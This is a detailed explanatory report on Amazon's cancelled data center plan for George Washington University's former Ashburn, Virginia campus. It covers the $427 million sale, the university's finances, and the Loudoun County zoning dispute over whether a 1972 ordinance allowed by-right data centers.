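# Amazon's cancelled data centers on the George Washington University campus in Ashburn, Virginia

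## Data centers in Loudoun County and how land use is approved there

On October 20, 2026, Amazon agreed to withdraw its plan for four data center buildings in Ashburn, a community in Loudoun County, Virginia, west of Washington, D.C. The site was the 122-acre Virginia Science and Technology Campus, which Amazon had bought from George Washington University in March for $427 million. According to Potomac Local News' *Amazon drops data center plan for GW campus in Ashburn* (2026), Amazon will give the county 25 of those acres and apply to rezone the rest for housing and other uses. A photo caption in Hong's *Amazon abandons $427 million GW campus data center plan* (2026) incorrectly states that Amazon backed out of the purchase. Amazon dropped only the building plan.

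### What a data center is

A data center is a building that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running around the clock. The computers store data, run websites and do the processing behind AI. Much of the industry's business is renting out these computers over the internet, which is called "cloud computing." Amazon's cloud business is Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon Data Services, which bought the campus, is a subsidiary focused on cloud computing platforms, according to *GW sells Ashburn campus to Amazon subsidiary for $427M* (Janney, 2026).

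AI raises the demand for power because training a large model keeps thousands of specialized chips busy for weeks or months, and every user request after that takes more chip time. These chips also draw far more electricity than the processors in ordinary servers, and operators pack them close together. A building full of AI hardware can therefore need several times the power of an ordinary data center of the same size, and more elaborate cooling. Floor area is thus a poor guide to how much computing a building can do. The size of its electrical connection is a better one, but newspapers and county governments mostly measure data centers in square feet.

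### Why they gathered around Ashburn

Data centers cluster in Loudoun County mainly because of its fiber-optic cable. Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*, which relays reporting by the New York Times, traces the cluster to federal government demand, which brought the first fiber lines to the area. Companies laid much more fiber during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and AOL, then a leading internet provider, moved its headquarters there in 1996. Data centers benefit from being near the cables and one another because they constantly exchange traffic, and distance adds delay and cost.

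A market study from neighboring Prince William County (2021) supports this account, attributing Loudoun's growth since the 1990s primarily to the density of its fiber networks. It ranks high-bandwidth connections as the most critical factor in choosing a site, above electricity, water, skilled workers and incentives. The study also helps explain why the cluster stayed in Loudoun, since modernizing the equipment in an existing data center is generally far cheaper than moving and building a new one.

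Data centers need a lot of land as well as fiber, and Loudoun had the land. Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County’s commercial tax base initiative turned Virginia into a data* describes the county as rural, although Fortune (2023) put its population above 400,000. Electricity was also cheap. Prince William County (2022) advertised "affordable and abundant electricity" to the industry, along with dense fiber and a competitive tax rate, which suggests what developers in the region wanted. According to Tom's Hardware, Loudoun began classifying data centers with offices in 2000, so companies could build them with little oversight.

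In 2009 Virginia's legislature exempted eligible data center equipment from sales tax, as Area Development's *Digital Realty Trust Invests $150 Million To Expand Loudoun County* records. The exemption is valuable because data centers replace their computers every few years. SDI Alliance's *Loudon Tax Incentives* quotes a 2019 finding by the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission that 90% of the investment by companies receiving the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. But every Virginia county could offer the same exemption, so it doesn't explain why companies chose Loudoun over other counties in the state. It also can't explain how the cluster began, since Loudoun already had 29 data centers in 2007.

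Amazon dates its first Virginia data center to 2006, the year it launched its Northern Virginia cloud region, a group of data centers that customers can choose as one location. Joshua Weissman, the AWS vice president for data center delivery, told Hong that the company had invested more than $63 billion in Loudoun since 2011 and had more than 3,400 employees there.

### How large the cluster is

Loudoun County counts about 233 data center buildings with about 56.5 million square feet of space, Hong reports. In 2016 the magazine Site Selection put the total at 9 million square feet, so it has grown more than sixfold in ten years. Undated pages give figures of 25 million and 49 million, which are most likely earlier totals. Northern Virginia had more data centers than the next five largest US markets combined, according to a Northern Virginia Technology Council count that Fortune cited in 2023.

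Tom's Hardware and WTOP's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026), a story from the Virginia Mercury, both give a higher count of more than 250 data centers. No published source explains the difference, which is less than a tenth. The counts may date from different months, or the higher one may include buildings still under construction. One may also count buildings while the other counts facilities, several of which can share a building.

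Amazon's plan was ordinary by local standards. The site plan it filed on July 28, 2026 called for a total of more than 800,000 square feet in four buildings, according to *Amazon data center campus plan for Ashburn hits Loudoun opposition* (JoJack, 2026). That is about 1.4% of the county's existing data center space, or roughly 200,000 square feet per building, a little below the county average of about 240,000. *Amazon Plans 4 Data Centers on George Washington University's Loudoun Campus* (Roth, 2026) gives about 400,000 square feet for the same four buildings. Since each was to have two stories, the smaller number may be their combined footprint and the larger one their total floor space.

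### How a building gets approved

The county divides its land into zoning districts. In each district, the zoning ordinance allows some uses outright, allows others only with permission from the Board of Supervisors (the county's elected governing body), and prohibits the rest.

A **by-right** use is one that the ordinance allows outright. The owner still has to file a **site plan**, a technical drawing of the buildings, roads and utilities, which county staff check against the rules. Under Loudoun County's *Zoning Ordinance* (2024), the applicant must show that a data center's site plan conforms to the standards for data centers, which include rules for façades, and to the rest of the ordinance. Staff approve a plan that conforms, whether or not the county wants a data center on that spot.

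By-right cases alarm neighbors because they get no public hearing and no elected official can vote against the project. Juli Briskman, the supervisor whose district includes the campus, described Amazon's application as an administrative process with no Planning Commission review, public hearings or board vote. Residents can still write to the staff or to their supervisor. (JoJack, who quotes Briskman, also has Amazon "seeking by-right approval from county supervisors", but by-right approval comes from staff.) Local coverage often calls the board's decisions "legislative". Blue Ridge Leader's *Briskman Flags Data Center Risk at Former GWU Campus*, for example, defines by-right development as development without legislative approval.

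Staff of Loudoun County (2022) told the board in a memo about land along Route 7, the highway that runs past the campus, that it could not prohibit by-right data centers under the existing rules. Some parcels there were in districts that allowed data centers by-right, even though the county's 2019 general plan did not envision them in the corridor. A general plan sets out what a county hopes to see built and where, while the zoning ordinance is the binding law. The board could change the rules, but that required a legislative process, and the change would take time to have any effect.

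A **special exception** is the board's permission for a particular use on a particular site. The Planning Commission, an appointed body, holds a hearing on the application and makes a recommendation. The board then holds its own hearing and votes. The supervisors have discretion to weigh traffic, noise or the nearness of houses, and they can attach conditions to a permit or refuse it. In March 2025 Loudoun's board began requiring special exceptions for new data centers, many of which had previously needed only a site plan.

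A **rezoning** changes the district itself, and with it the whole list of uses that the land may have. It follows the same path through the Planning Commission and the board, with public hearings at both. In Arcola, elsewhere in Loudoun, homeowners on Hiddenwood Lane decided to sell after the board approved a data center development next to their homes. Their land was zoned residential, which made it useless to a data center company, so they applied to rezone it as an industrial park and suggested that it could hold three data centers. Shortly before the board was due to make the final decision, the applicants asked to defer the vote, Data Center Dynamics reported. Rezonings are slow. Phyllis Randall, who chairs the board, expects the one that Amazon has promised for the campus to take about a year, even on a fast track.

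When a county changes its land-use rules, **grandfathering** lets a project filed before the change go ahead under the old rules. Suppose a county allows car washes by-right along its main road, and a company files a site plan for one in January. In March the board votes to require a special exception for every new car wash, but grandfathers the plans already on file. The first company can build once staff have checked its plan. Another company that files in April, for the lot next door, has to go through the hearings and win a vote.

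When Loudoun's board changed the data center rules in March 2025, it grandfathered certain pending applications. Amazon filed its site plan sixteen months later but still sought by-right approval. Its argument relied on a 1972 ordinance that continued to govern the campus, and the county disputed that argument.

### Whether Amazon meant the buildings for AI

Several headlines describe the project as an AI project. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers* opens with "four new data centers" and doesn't mention AI there. The headline of FOX 5 DC's *George Washington University signs nearly $500M deal with Amazon* ends with "to build AI hub", but the article says only that the site "could become" one and that Amazon had not confirmed its plans.

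Amazon's public statements about the campus are vaguer than the headlines, and none of those cited here mentions AI. In March, its spokesperson confirmed the purchase to Janney but did not confirm any specific plans for the property. The company told WTOP that it constantly evaluates new locations according to customer demand, which could cover any kind of computing (*Loudoun County will fight to keep Amazon data center off just-sold GW*). The August statement that JoJack quotes calls the filing a concept site plan for a "redevelopment" of the campus. The plan was named Bridgefield Tech Center. When the company withdrew it in October, Weissman spoke about the community and the partnership with Randall (Williams, 2026, *Amazon Cancels Data Center Plans for GW Campus*).

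Press descriptions of the sale documents are no more specific. The Real Deal's *Amazon pays $427M for university’s Northern VA campus* (2026) reports that the buyer planned a "data or information technology center", and Newser's *GW University Campus Will Become an Amazon Data Center* uses the same phrase for something the deal allowed. Both rely on the GW Hatchet, the university's student newspaper, so they count as one source. Buddy Rizer, the county's director of economic development, who opposed the data centers, did mention AI. He told WTOP that the campus would be a great place for research and development in fields such as robotics, drones and "AI-related activity".

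The press called these "AI data centers", but no Amazon statement on record confirms the label. It may still have proved right, since AWS sells computing for AI along with its other services, and the buildings could have housed either. Amazon had also said it would not start construction until the university had fully left the site, possibly as late as 2031, so it did not need to decide in 2026 which chips to install. The amount of power Amazon wanted for the four buildings would be the best clue to their intended use, but neither JoJack nor Roth reports a figure.

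## How George Washington University sold its campus to Amazon

George Washington University (GW), a private university in Washington, D.C., opened the Ashburn campus in 1991 on 50 acres that Robert H. Smith, a local developer and GW trustee, had donated. The campus later grew to 122 acres and six buildings, according to GW's *VSTC Roadmap & Transition Planning Initiative* (2026), a set of slides for a staff meeting. (VSTC is the university's abbreviation for the campus.) According to the slides, the campus was originally meant to bring more students and more research, but it "has not met its initial purpose."

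JoJack reports that the campus still housed 17 research units, such as labs and institutes, and more than 20 programs leading to a degree or certificate. The School of Nursing is the largest unit that officials mention by name.

Ellen Scully-Russ, a former professor who joined GW in 2009 to lead a program in Ashburn, blames the university for the campus's decline. She told Hong (2026), in *Universities are buying and selling property for data centers*, that the buildings were newer than those in Washington and in some respects better equipped, but GW never worked out how to make them central to its strategy. Over five or six years it stopped replacing faculty who left, and it eventually cut the teaching assistants. If she is right, GW caused some of the underuse it later gave as a reason to sell. Neither her account nor the slides include enrollment figures that would settle this.

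### The university's finances

GW was also short of money. Commercial Property Executive's *Amazon Pays $427M for Northern Virginia Campus* cites a Washington Business Journal report that the university had a structural deficit of $24 million as of July 2025, meaning its regular spending exceeded its regular income. GW cut its fiscal 2026 budget by 3%, froze hiring until October and laid off 43 people in late September, according to The GW Hatchet's *Faculty senators say officials must disclose administrative budget cuts* (2026). Graduate and international enrollment was falling, which the newspaper links to the Trump administration's visa restrictions and its cuts to federal loans for graduate students. The fiscal 2027 budget cuts another $46.5 million.

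Bruno Fernandes, GW's chief financial officer, said in GW Today's *GW Leaders Discuss Sale of Virginia Science and Technology Campus* (2026) that the money from the sale would not resolve the underlying causes of the university's deficit. He said GW sold the campus to profit from the region's "rapidly rising land prices."

The timing fits his account. Commercial Observer's *Amazon Pays $427M for 122-Acre NoVA Campus* reports that Fernandes told the GW Hatchet several buyers had approached the university in late 2024. The layoffs came most of a year later. The budget trouble probably made the offers harder to refuse, but it didn't prompt them.

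### A secret that lasted three days

GW closed the sale on the morning of February 27, 2026. Its president, Ellen Granberg, announced it that day in a letter, *Announcing the Sale of GW’s Virginia Science and Technology Campus* (2026). She described the terms as "very favorable" but did not disclose the buyer or the price because the sales agreement required confidentiality.

The GW Hatchet reported on Monday, March 2, that Amazon Data Services had bought the campus for $427,299,350, according to real estate records. Kronzer (2026) reported in *Amazon Data Services purchases GW’s Ashburn campus for $427 million* that Julia Garbitt, a university spokeswoman, then confirmed the details. JoJack, also using property records, dates the purchase to March 2, but that is most likely the day the county recorded the deed, since Granberg had announced the closing three days earlier.

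Granberg told the GW Faculty Senate (2026) that confidentiality "helped us get the best possible outcome," and that she could name the buyer and price once they became public. She did not explain how secrecy had helped. It lasted three days after the closing, which can't have helped anyone much, so the benefit must have come earlier, during the negotiations. Amazon may have wanted to own the land before the county and the neighbors knew whom to oppose. If they had known, Loudoun's supervisors could also have tried to tighten the rules for the site while the university still owned it. Companies often buy land quietly for a more ordinary reason, to keep rival bidders from learning what they are willing to pay.

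### Five more years without rent

The agreement lets GW keep running its programs on the campus for up to five years. Garbitt told the GW Hatchet that the university would pay no rent in that time, according to The Washington Times (2026).

GW intends to use much of the period. The smallest units will move in summer 2027 at the earliest, and large ones such as the School of Nursing no earlier than summer 2028, according to GW Today's *VSTC Transition* (2026). Some programs may go to the main campus in the Foggy Bottom neighborhood of Washington, about 30 miles away. Others may go to Research Place, a building where GW owns space that it left out of the sale.

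This right to stay was expensive for Amazon, which paid in full for land it might not be able to build on until 2031. Until then, the university has the use of both the money and the buildings. At 5% simple interest, tying up $427 million for five years costs about $107 million.

### Where the money goes

Phil Wirtz, a business professor and faculty senator, asked in May how much of the $427 million would remain after moving costs. Granberg said at least $350 million, The GW Hatchet reported. GW has dedicated $200 million of that to scholarships and put the other $150 million in an endowment meant mainly to support research. That leaves up to $77 million for the move, the staff bonuses and any other costs. The bonuses are $2,500 for full-time faculty with benefits and $1,250 for part-time faculty. Granberg wrote that they did not replace the merit raises GW had skipped that year.

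The officials were right that the sale would not balance the budget. The endowment will pay out 4.5% to 5% a year, or about $7 million on the research share. Even the whole $350 million would yield at most $17.5 million a year at that rate, which is less than the $24 million deficit, and GW has already promised the money to other purposes.

The Real Deal calls the fund a quasi-endowment and reports that GW will not use it to back the debts of its medical enterprise. A quasi-endowment is money that a university's board has decided to invest for the long term. Donors' conditions usually protect the principal of a true endowment, but GW's trustees could later vote to spend this fund.

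### What the deed permits and how much land it covers

The deed authorizes a "data or information technology center" on the site, according to the GW Hatchet. Reuters' *Amazon data center unit acquires George Washington University Virginia campus* (2026) and Quartz's *In Ashburn, Virginia, campuses don’t just educate. They appreciate* both cite the Hatchet for this detail.

A seller can use a deed to limit what the buyer does with the land, so a clause that permits a data center probably means that GW agreed not to block one. The clause would not require Amazon to build anything, and it could not override the county's zoning. But it suggests that the university knew the land was likely to become a data center site.

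Published figures for the size of the campus also differ. JoJack gives 111 acres, and a few sources round to 120. The GW Hatchet, using the real estate records, gives roughly 122, as do the university's slides. The price also supports 122. Such an uneven total, $427,299,350, suggests that the two sides multiplied an agreed rate per acre by a surveyed area. A rate of exactly $3.5 million an acre gives 122.09 acres, while 111 acres would require a less round rate of about $3.85 million. The smaller figure may leave out a parcel or some roads, but no source explains the difference.

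### Why the price was so high

The campus had an assessed value of $107.3 million, about a quarter of what Amazon paid. Supervisor Juli Briskman argued from this gap that Amazon must intend to build data centers, as Blue Ridge Leader reported. Her conclusion proved correct in July, when Amazon filed its site plan, but the assessment exaggerates the premium. The Real Deal reports that the county put the campus's market value at about $207 million in 2026, so Amazon paid roughly double. (Commercial Observer describes the $207 million as covering all of GW's assets in the county. If so, the campus alone was worth less and the premium was larger.)

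Recent sales of data center land, three of which Commercial Observer lists, are a better guide to what Amazon was paying for. Commercial Observer treats the Devlin Technology Park sale as a 270-acre purchase, but Amazon bought only about 188.5 of those acres, according to Virginia Business' *Amazon buys 189 acres in Prince William tech park for $700M* (2025).

| Site | County | Sold | Acres | Price | Price per acre |
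|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GW campus, Ashburn | Loudoun | February 2026 | 122 | $427.3 million | $3.5 million |
| Land near Leesburg | Loudoun | November 2025 | 97 | $615 million | $6.3 million |
| Devlin Technology Park | Prince William | Fall 2025 | 188.5 | $700 million | $3.7 million |
| Land sold to Microsoft | Prince William | Early 2024 | 124 | $465.5 million | $3.8 million |

According to CoStar's *Amazon buys $700 million site in Virginia as data center demand surges*, the buyer near Leesburg was an affiliate of SDC Capital Partners, which invests in digital infrastructure. That sale is the only other one in Loudoun, and the campus sold for little more than half its price per acre. The two Prince William sales were much closer to the campus in price per acre. Northern Virginia Magazine's *Amazon Buys Northern Virginia Data Center Site for Record $700 Million* calls $3.7 million an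 acre "not unusual for data center land."

Devlin also shows that much of such a price comes from permission to build. The homebuilder Stanley Martin spent $51 million assembling the 270 acres, or about $190,000 an acre, according to The Real Deal's *Amazon drops historic sum on Virginia data center site* (2025). It then had the county rezone the land for up to 3.5 million square feet of data centers and three substations, which lower the voltage of transmission-line power for local use. Amazon paid nearly 20 times as much per acre as Stanley Martin. The rising market accounts for some of the increase, but the rezoning must account for much of it. Data center companies can afford such prices because land, even at millions of dollars an acre, is a small part of the cost of a building full of servers.

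The supervisors had not approved data centers on GW's campus, and Amazon might have to wait five years to build there, yet it paid almost the Devlin rate. Measured by floor space, the campus cost much more than Devlin. The four buildings that Amazon later proposed totaled a little over 800,000 square feet, so the land cost about $530 per square foot of data center. The Devlin land cost $200 per square foot if Amazon acquired the whole building allowance, or about $290 if it acquired only a share in proportion to the land.

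Either Amazon was confident that it could build without a vote, or it was willing to take a chance on an unusually well-placed site. Either way, Amazon bore the risk. GW collected a data center price without a zoning fight, whereas Stanley Martin had to win its rezoning before it could collect one. The sale had closed long before Amazon gave up the data centers in October.

### Complaints about how GW handled the sale

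Sean Farney, a data center strategist at the real estate firm JLL, called the sale "a huge win" for the university, Amazon and the community. He told Commercial Property Executive that Amazon would be reusing a developed site, but the plan Amazon filed in July would have replaced the campus with new buildings.

People on the campus objected mostly to how they found out. Scully-Russ told Hong that, as far as she knew, faculty and students did not know GW was discussing a sale. The university held town halls afterward, which she thought came too late to count as consultation. She accepted that GW's finances made the decision easier to understand. More broadly, she worried that universities were giving up teaching and research space to a data center boom that she considers a short-term bubble.

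By June the complaints had shifted to the move. More than 300 faculty and staff members came to a town hall on June 9, where George Washington University's slides listed where programs would go, who could work remotely and how it would handle commuting and parking costs as undecided. A column in The GW Hatchet on June 26 called its efforts to involve the campus "too little too late" and faulted it for having no concrete relocation plan four months after the sale. By then GW had hired two consulting firms and begun interviewing departments, and the first moves were still a year away. But it had also had more than a year to start planning before it signed, since buyers first approached it in late 2024. Secrecy made that difficult, because GW could hardly ask departments where they wanted to move without revealing that it might sell.

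County officials had a similar grievance. Briskman said that neither GW nor Amazon spoke with her before the sale. The county was only partly "blindsided," the word WTOP uses, because Rizer, the county's economic development director, had heard rumors that GW was trying to sell and had spent "four or five months" seeking a meeting about them. At a meeting, he could have warned the university, and through it any buyer, that the supervisors did not want data centers there. That might not have stopped the sale, since the county had power over the site's zoning but GW was free to sell to whomever it liked. Rizer acknowledged to LoudounNow, a local news outlet, that GW had "every right" to decide the best use of its property.

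## Whether Amazon could build without a vote of the county board

The plan Amazon filed on July 28, 2026, under the name Bridgefield Tech Center, included four data center buildings and three multi-story parking garages. Three of the data centers would have been north of George Washington Boulevard and west of University Drive, according to Roth. The fourth would have been south of the boulevard and east of Presidential Drive.

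Roth's figure of about 400,000 square feet, from the local newspaper the Loudoun Times-Mirror, seems likely to be the footprint of the two-story buildings. If so, they would have covered only about 9 of the campus's 122 acres. JoJack reports 800,000 square feet of floor space, but even that is only about half as much per acre as Prince William County allowed at Devlin Technology Park, so Amazon may have meant to add buildings later.

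Amazon called the filing "the first formal step in a lengthy review process." It probably filed in 2026 to get approval while the rules still allowed it, since construction might not begin until 2031. The supervisors voted that month to have staff prepare a pause on new data center applications.

### The argument for approval by staff

None of the Amazon statements that JoJack quotes sets out a legal argument for building without a special exception. The fullest published account comes from an opponent, Supervisor Juli Briskman, and it runs as follows:

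1. The campus lies in the Route 28 Tax District, where landowners pay an extra tax for transportation improvements. The county's 1972 zoning ordinance still governs the site.
2. The 1972 ordinance allows offices on the campus by-right.
3. In 2000 the county's zoning administrator, the official who interprets the ordinance, issued a written determination that treats data centers as offices.
4. Data centers are therefore by-right on the campus, and staff can approve them without a vote.

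Loudoun County has told residents that it "is required to approve" by-right data centers that satisfy the ordinance, so staff would have had little discretion at the last step.

The 2000 determination was important well beyond this campus. In Murph's *Data Center Boom* (2026), a feature in the D.C. Bar's magazine, Michael Turner, vice chair of the Board of Supervisors, recalls that the county did not realize companies would buy land in office parks and later build data centers there. Planners had intended the office parks to be "nestled in among residential neighborhoods."

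Treating data centers as offices may also explain the three garages. Data centers need little parking, but if they are legally offices, the parking requirements for offices may apply to them too. Turner's policy paper on the industry, *Loudoun County, Virginia* (2024), lists how little traffic data centers generate among the reasons the supervisors welcomed them.

In March, after the sale, an Amazon spokesperson told WTOP that any development of the campus would involve community input and "transparent public processes." The by-right route fit poorly with that promise because approval by staff requires no public hearing, although Amazon could have held its own meetings.

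### Why an ordinance from 1972 still applied

Loudoun County replaced most of its 1972 zoning ordinance in 1993 and adopted another rewrite in December 2023. The old rules still apply to some land because of a deal over Route 28, the highway that runs past Dulles International Airport. In the 1980s, businesses along Route 28 wanted a better road.

Under the Code of Virginia's *Multicounty Transportation Improvement Districts*, owners of at least 51% of the commercial and industrial land in each county, measured by area or value, could petition for a special tax district. The counties could then charge commercial and industrial property up to 20 cents per $100 of value each year, on top of ordinary taxes, to pay for the road. In exchange, the owners received "long-term zoning and land use protection." Owners paying for a highway for decades did not want the county to ban offices or factories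 beside it once it was finished.

The protection is especially strong in districts that counties created before July 1992. The rules on uses, density, setbacks, building heights, parking and open space that were in force on the day the district began must "remain at least as permissive." The county can't tighten them unless the owner asks for a change or certain state and federal laws, mainly on water quality, require one. The Route 28 district dates from the late 1980s, and the Code refers to bonds issued for it under a 1988 act. Loudoun's 1972 ordinance was in force at that time.

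The protection expires on July 1, 2037, or earlier if the district pays off its debts. The university's right to stay could have taken up about half the time Amazon had to use the old rules.

Loudoun County accepted all this in its *Zoning Ordinance Rewrite Change Highlights*, a web page from December 2023. The page explains that land under the 1972 ordinance stays there until the owner gives up the protection by applying for a rezoning or for a "zoning conversion," which moves the land into the current ordinance. Some owners may have converted, so some properties in the district may no longer be under the 1972 rules, though JoJack's description could suggest otherwise.

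An owner who rezones land for housing must also pay a lump sum equal to the present value of the special taxes that the district will lose. For the campus, this sum would be modest. The Real Deal reported a 2026 market value of $207 million for the land. At the maximum rate, the tax on that value would be about $414,000 a year, or about $4 million over ten years before discounting.

County officials had long worried about by-right data centers along Route 7. Buddy Rizer's economic development department wrote in a study for Loudoun County (2022) that it had "by practice" worked with the industry to discourage building there. The department now wanted a formal ban, and staff proposed an overlay district, an extra layer of rules on top of existing zoning. Such a ban could have covered land under the newer ordinance, but not land whose owner had Route 28 protection, because it would have made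 the old rules stricter.

Later that year the supervisors also considered a committee's recommendation to amend the conversion process, but instead told staff to look for alternatives, according to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County, Virginia, Board Revises Data Center Policies and Regulations* (2022). An easier or more attractive conversion might have led some owners to move their land to the current ordinance before data center companies bought it. Without one, the county depended largely on persuasion, which was impossible when it did not know who the buyer was.

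### The county's answer

On March 18, 2025, the county supervisors voted 7-2 to make data centers a special exception use in the districts that had allowed them by-right, according to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*. That rule is the county's best known, but the least useful for determining whether Amazon could build without a board vote.

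According to Schneider and Stolley (2025), in *Loudoun County, Virginia, Eliminates By-Right Data Center Development*, the board exempted a project if the county had its application under review by February 12, 2025, the site was more than 500 feet from residential areas, and the applicant made no substantial changes. Turner counts 22 data centers that qualified. Amazon filed more than 17 months after the cutoff, so it did not qualify for this exemption.

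Some reports date the special exception rule to 2023. Briskman told The Washington Post that a zoning change that year required a special exception on the campus, according to Commercial Property Executive. She was referring to the December 2023 rewrite. Blue Ridge Leader reports that it ended by-right data centers in the Planned Development–Research Development Park district, which includes the campus. Turner's timeline confirms that the rewrite added special exceptions in research parks and office parks. The 2025 vote extended the requirement to the rest of the county.

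Neither rule settled the dispute, because the county had written both into the newer ordinance. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that wants fewer data centers, notes in its guide *Data Centers in Loudoun* that by-right approval still applies "in areas administered under earlier zoning ordinances."

County officials publicly disagreed about whether Amazon needed the board's approval. Rizer told WTOP in March that "we do not think that data centers can be built there by right," and that Amazon would have to come before the board. Shortly before the board's meeting on April 7, Briskman warned residents that Amazon could pursue data centers by right because of the 1972 ordinance. Her statement deserves more weight because she opposed the project and had good reason to say that the county could stop it.

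The county had to separate data centers from offices to block that route. On July 30, two days after Amazon filed, zoning administrator Teresa Miller issued an opinion, at Rizer's request, that the 2000 policy was obsolete. If Miller was correct, the by-right permission for offices no longer covered data centers, and Amazon needed the supervisors' consent in some form. That takes five votes on the nine-member board, and Rizer had already said he did not expect Amazon to get them.

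### How strong the two cases were

Amazon had a strong case about which ordinance applied, because the state law is explicit, the county's own web page is consistent with it, and a later county rule can't override it. Most of the uncertainty was about the 2000 determination, including which ordinance it interpreted.

Briskman describes the ruling as an interpretation of the 1972 ordinance. According to Turner's timeline, the zoning administrator compared data centers to office buildings "in the 1993 Zoning Ordinance." If Turner is right, Amazon was relying on a ruling about a different ordinance from the one that governed its land. It could still have argued that "office" meant the same thing in both, but it would have had no official ruling on the 1972 text.

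Whether the determination could have become obsolete also depends on which version is right. The county first mentioned data centers in the 1993 ordinance in 2003, according to Turner. In 2014 it defined them as a separate use, allowed by right in five of 41 zoning districts, according to Murph, so a ruling that classified them as offices was no longer needed. The county replaced the 1993 ordinance altogether in 2023, so a determination about that ordinance would be obsolete.

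The same reasoning works poorly for the 1972 ordinance. State law prevented the county from tightening it in the Route 28 district, so the later definitions did not apply there. If the text about offices stayed the same, it's hard to see why a reading from 2000 would no longer apply. The county would have had to argue that the reading was wrong from the start, or that data centers had changed too much for the comparison to hold.

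The evidence favors Briskman's version. Turner was writing a short history of the industry, where the distinction didn't matter, while Briskman was addressing this site specifically. Rizer would also have had little reason to ask for an opinion on the determination unless he thought it might apply to the campus. And the zoning administrator in 2000 could have meant it to cover both ordinances, since both were in use. Still, JoJack reports only Miller's conclusion, not her reasons, and the wording of the determination would matter more than anyone's summary of it.

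The county had a better argument under state law. The Code preserves the zoning text and regulations in force when the district began in the late 1980s, and the determination came more than a decade later. On this view, the law protected Amazon's right to build an office, but not a later official's opinion about what counts as one. Amazon could reply that the determination only explained what the text had always allowed.

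A court would then have had to consider the word "office" on its own. In ordinary English, a windowless building full of servers, with backup generators outside and few people inside, is not an office. Turner's comment to Murph supports that reading, since the county had allowed offices near homes on the assumption that they would be quiet. But Virginia courts give weight to an interpretation that local officials have applied consistently for years, and Loudoun had treated data centers as offices from 2000 until it gave them their own rules. Owners had bought land and companies had built in reliance on that interpretation.

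Neither side could be confident of its case. Amazon's was probably stronger if the determination covered the 1972 ordinance, and the county's if it did not.

### How an owner can challenge a zoning ruling

Under § 15.2-2311 of the Virginia code, a landowner or anyone else harmed by a zoning administrator's decision generally has 30 days to appeal to the board of zoning appeals, a local panel separate from the Board of Supervisors. The panel presumes the administrator was correct, and the person appealing has to prove otherwise. Whoever loses can take the case to the circuit court, which decides questions of law without deferring to the panel.

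If Miller's opinion counted as an appealable decision, Amazon had until about August 29 to appeal it. The county might have argued that the opinion was only advice to a colleague, but that would have been awkward, because advice could not have blocked the site plan. If staff had rejected the plan because of the opinion, Amazon could have contested the rejection.

Amazon had recently used this procedure elsewhere. In October 2025, the zoning administrator in Warrenton, in neighboring Fauquier County, ruled on whether the company still had a right to build a data center in the town. In its *Statement of Justification*, Amazon Data Services asked the local appeals board to overturn the ruling, arguing that the town had given "unequivocal permission and assurances." Loudoun's supervisors therefore had good reason to take seriously the possibility of a legal fight over the campus.

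### When a right to build becomes vested

A vested right is one that a later change in the zoning rules can't take away. An owner in Virginia gets one when the government has taken a significant affirmative act allowing a specific project, the owner has relied on that act in good faith, and the owner has spent substantial money or taken on extensive obligations as a result.

The Town of Warrenton's *Amazon Vested Rights Determination* (2025) lists acts that can satisfy the first part, including a rezoning for a specific use, a special exception, a variance and an approved site plan. Filing a site plan is not on the list. Amazon could cite a special use permit approved by the town council in Warrenton, but in Ashburn it had an application that staff had received two days earlier.

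Buying the campus for $427 million did not give Amazon a vested right either. The price easily counts as a substantial expense, but an owner has to spend the money in reliance on an approval for a specific project, and nobody had approved one. A zoning administrator's ruling can support a vested right when it concerns the use of the owner's particular property and the time for challenging it has passed, so the determination of 2000 did not help Amazon if it was a general policy.

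Amazon could have asked for such a ruling on the campus before it paid. A favorable ruling would have been very valuable, and an unfavorable one would have let Amazon renegotiate or withdraw. But asking would have revealed to the county that someone wanted to put data centers there, while Amazon and the university were keeping the sale confidential. If Amazon chose not to ask, it gave up some legal certainty for secrecy.

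Vested rights mattered less here than in most zoning disputes. Owners usually need them because a county can otherwise change the rules at any time before it approves a project, but the Route 28 law already prevented Loudoun from doing that. Amazon could stay under the 1972 ordinance without an approved plan, though the law did not guarantee Amazon's preferred reading of the word "office."

### Whether an opinion two days later could bind the filing

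The timing of the interpretation was not in itself a legal defect, though it looks suspicious. Filing the plan had given Amazon no vested rights, so staff could review it under the zoning administrator's current interpretation, even if she had issued that interpretation after the plan arrived. Miller was also interpreting existing law rather than making a new rule, so if she was right, data centers already needed permission when Amazon filed.

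By the same logic, the opinion would not have protected the county in court if she was wrong, because staff can't refuse a by-right use on the basis of an official's misreading of the ordinance. A court would have looked at the text and the history of the determination, and a difference of two days would hardly have changed its reading of them. The request came from Rizer, who had publicly opposed the project since March. That might have made a judge more skeptical of the opinion, but it would not have made the opinion invalid.

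Amazon's best procedural argument was that the county had waited too long. Under state law, a zoning administrator generally can't change a written determination after 60 days if the person affected has materially changed position in good-faith reliance on it. The determination was 26 years old, and it was still in effect when Amazon bought the campus.

The county could have replied that the determination gave no assurance about the campus, since it apparently addressed data centers in general. It could also have argued that any buyer should have known to check, because the supervisors had ended by-right data centers almost a year before Amazon closed the purchase. But Rizer's and Briskman's public warnings about the campus came only after Amazon had paid, so they were weak evidence that its earlier reliance was unreasonable.

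### What a ruling would have meant for other landowners

A court would have had to decide whether the determination covered the 1972 ordinance and, if it did, whether the county could withdraw it after owners had relied on it for so long. It would also have had to decide whether the state's protection extends to such a reading or only to the text. Only the question of reliance depended much on Amazon's own conduct. The other two concerned every owner in the Route 28 district whose land is still under the 1972 ordinance and zoned to allow offices.

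If the 2000 policy is obsolete on the campus, as Miller concluded, it is presumably obsolete on those owners' land as well, and they, like Amazon, would need the board's consent to build a data center. The published accounts don't give the number of parcels or acres involved. Existing data centers are safer. A county committee acknowledged that they have vested rights from earlier approvals and, in some cases, Route 28 protection, according to Data Center Frontier's *Loudoun County Prepares New Rules for Where Data Centers Should Be Built*. Turner said at the time that the county had asked the industry to come and build there.

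Both sides had a reason to avoid a judgment, because it could have affected other land. If the county had lost, by-right development could have reopened on other protected parcels, possibly until 2037. A ruling against Amazon could have reduced the value of any similar land it owned. Amazon had more than 20 parcels in Loudoun by 2024, according to a study that WTOP cites, but it's unclear how many were under the 1972 ordinance.

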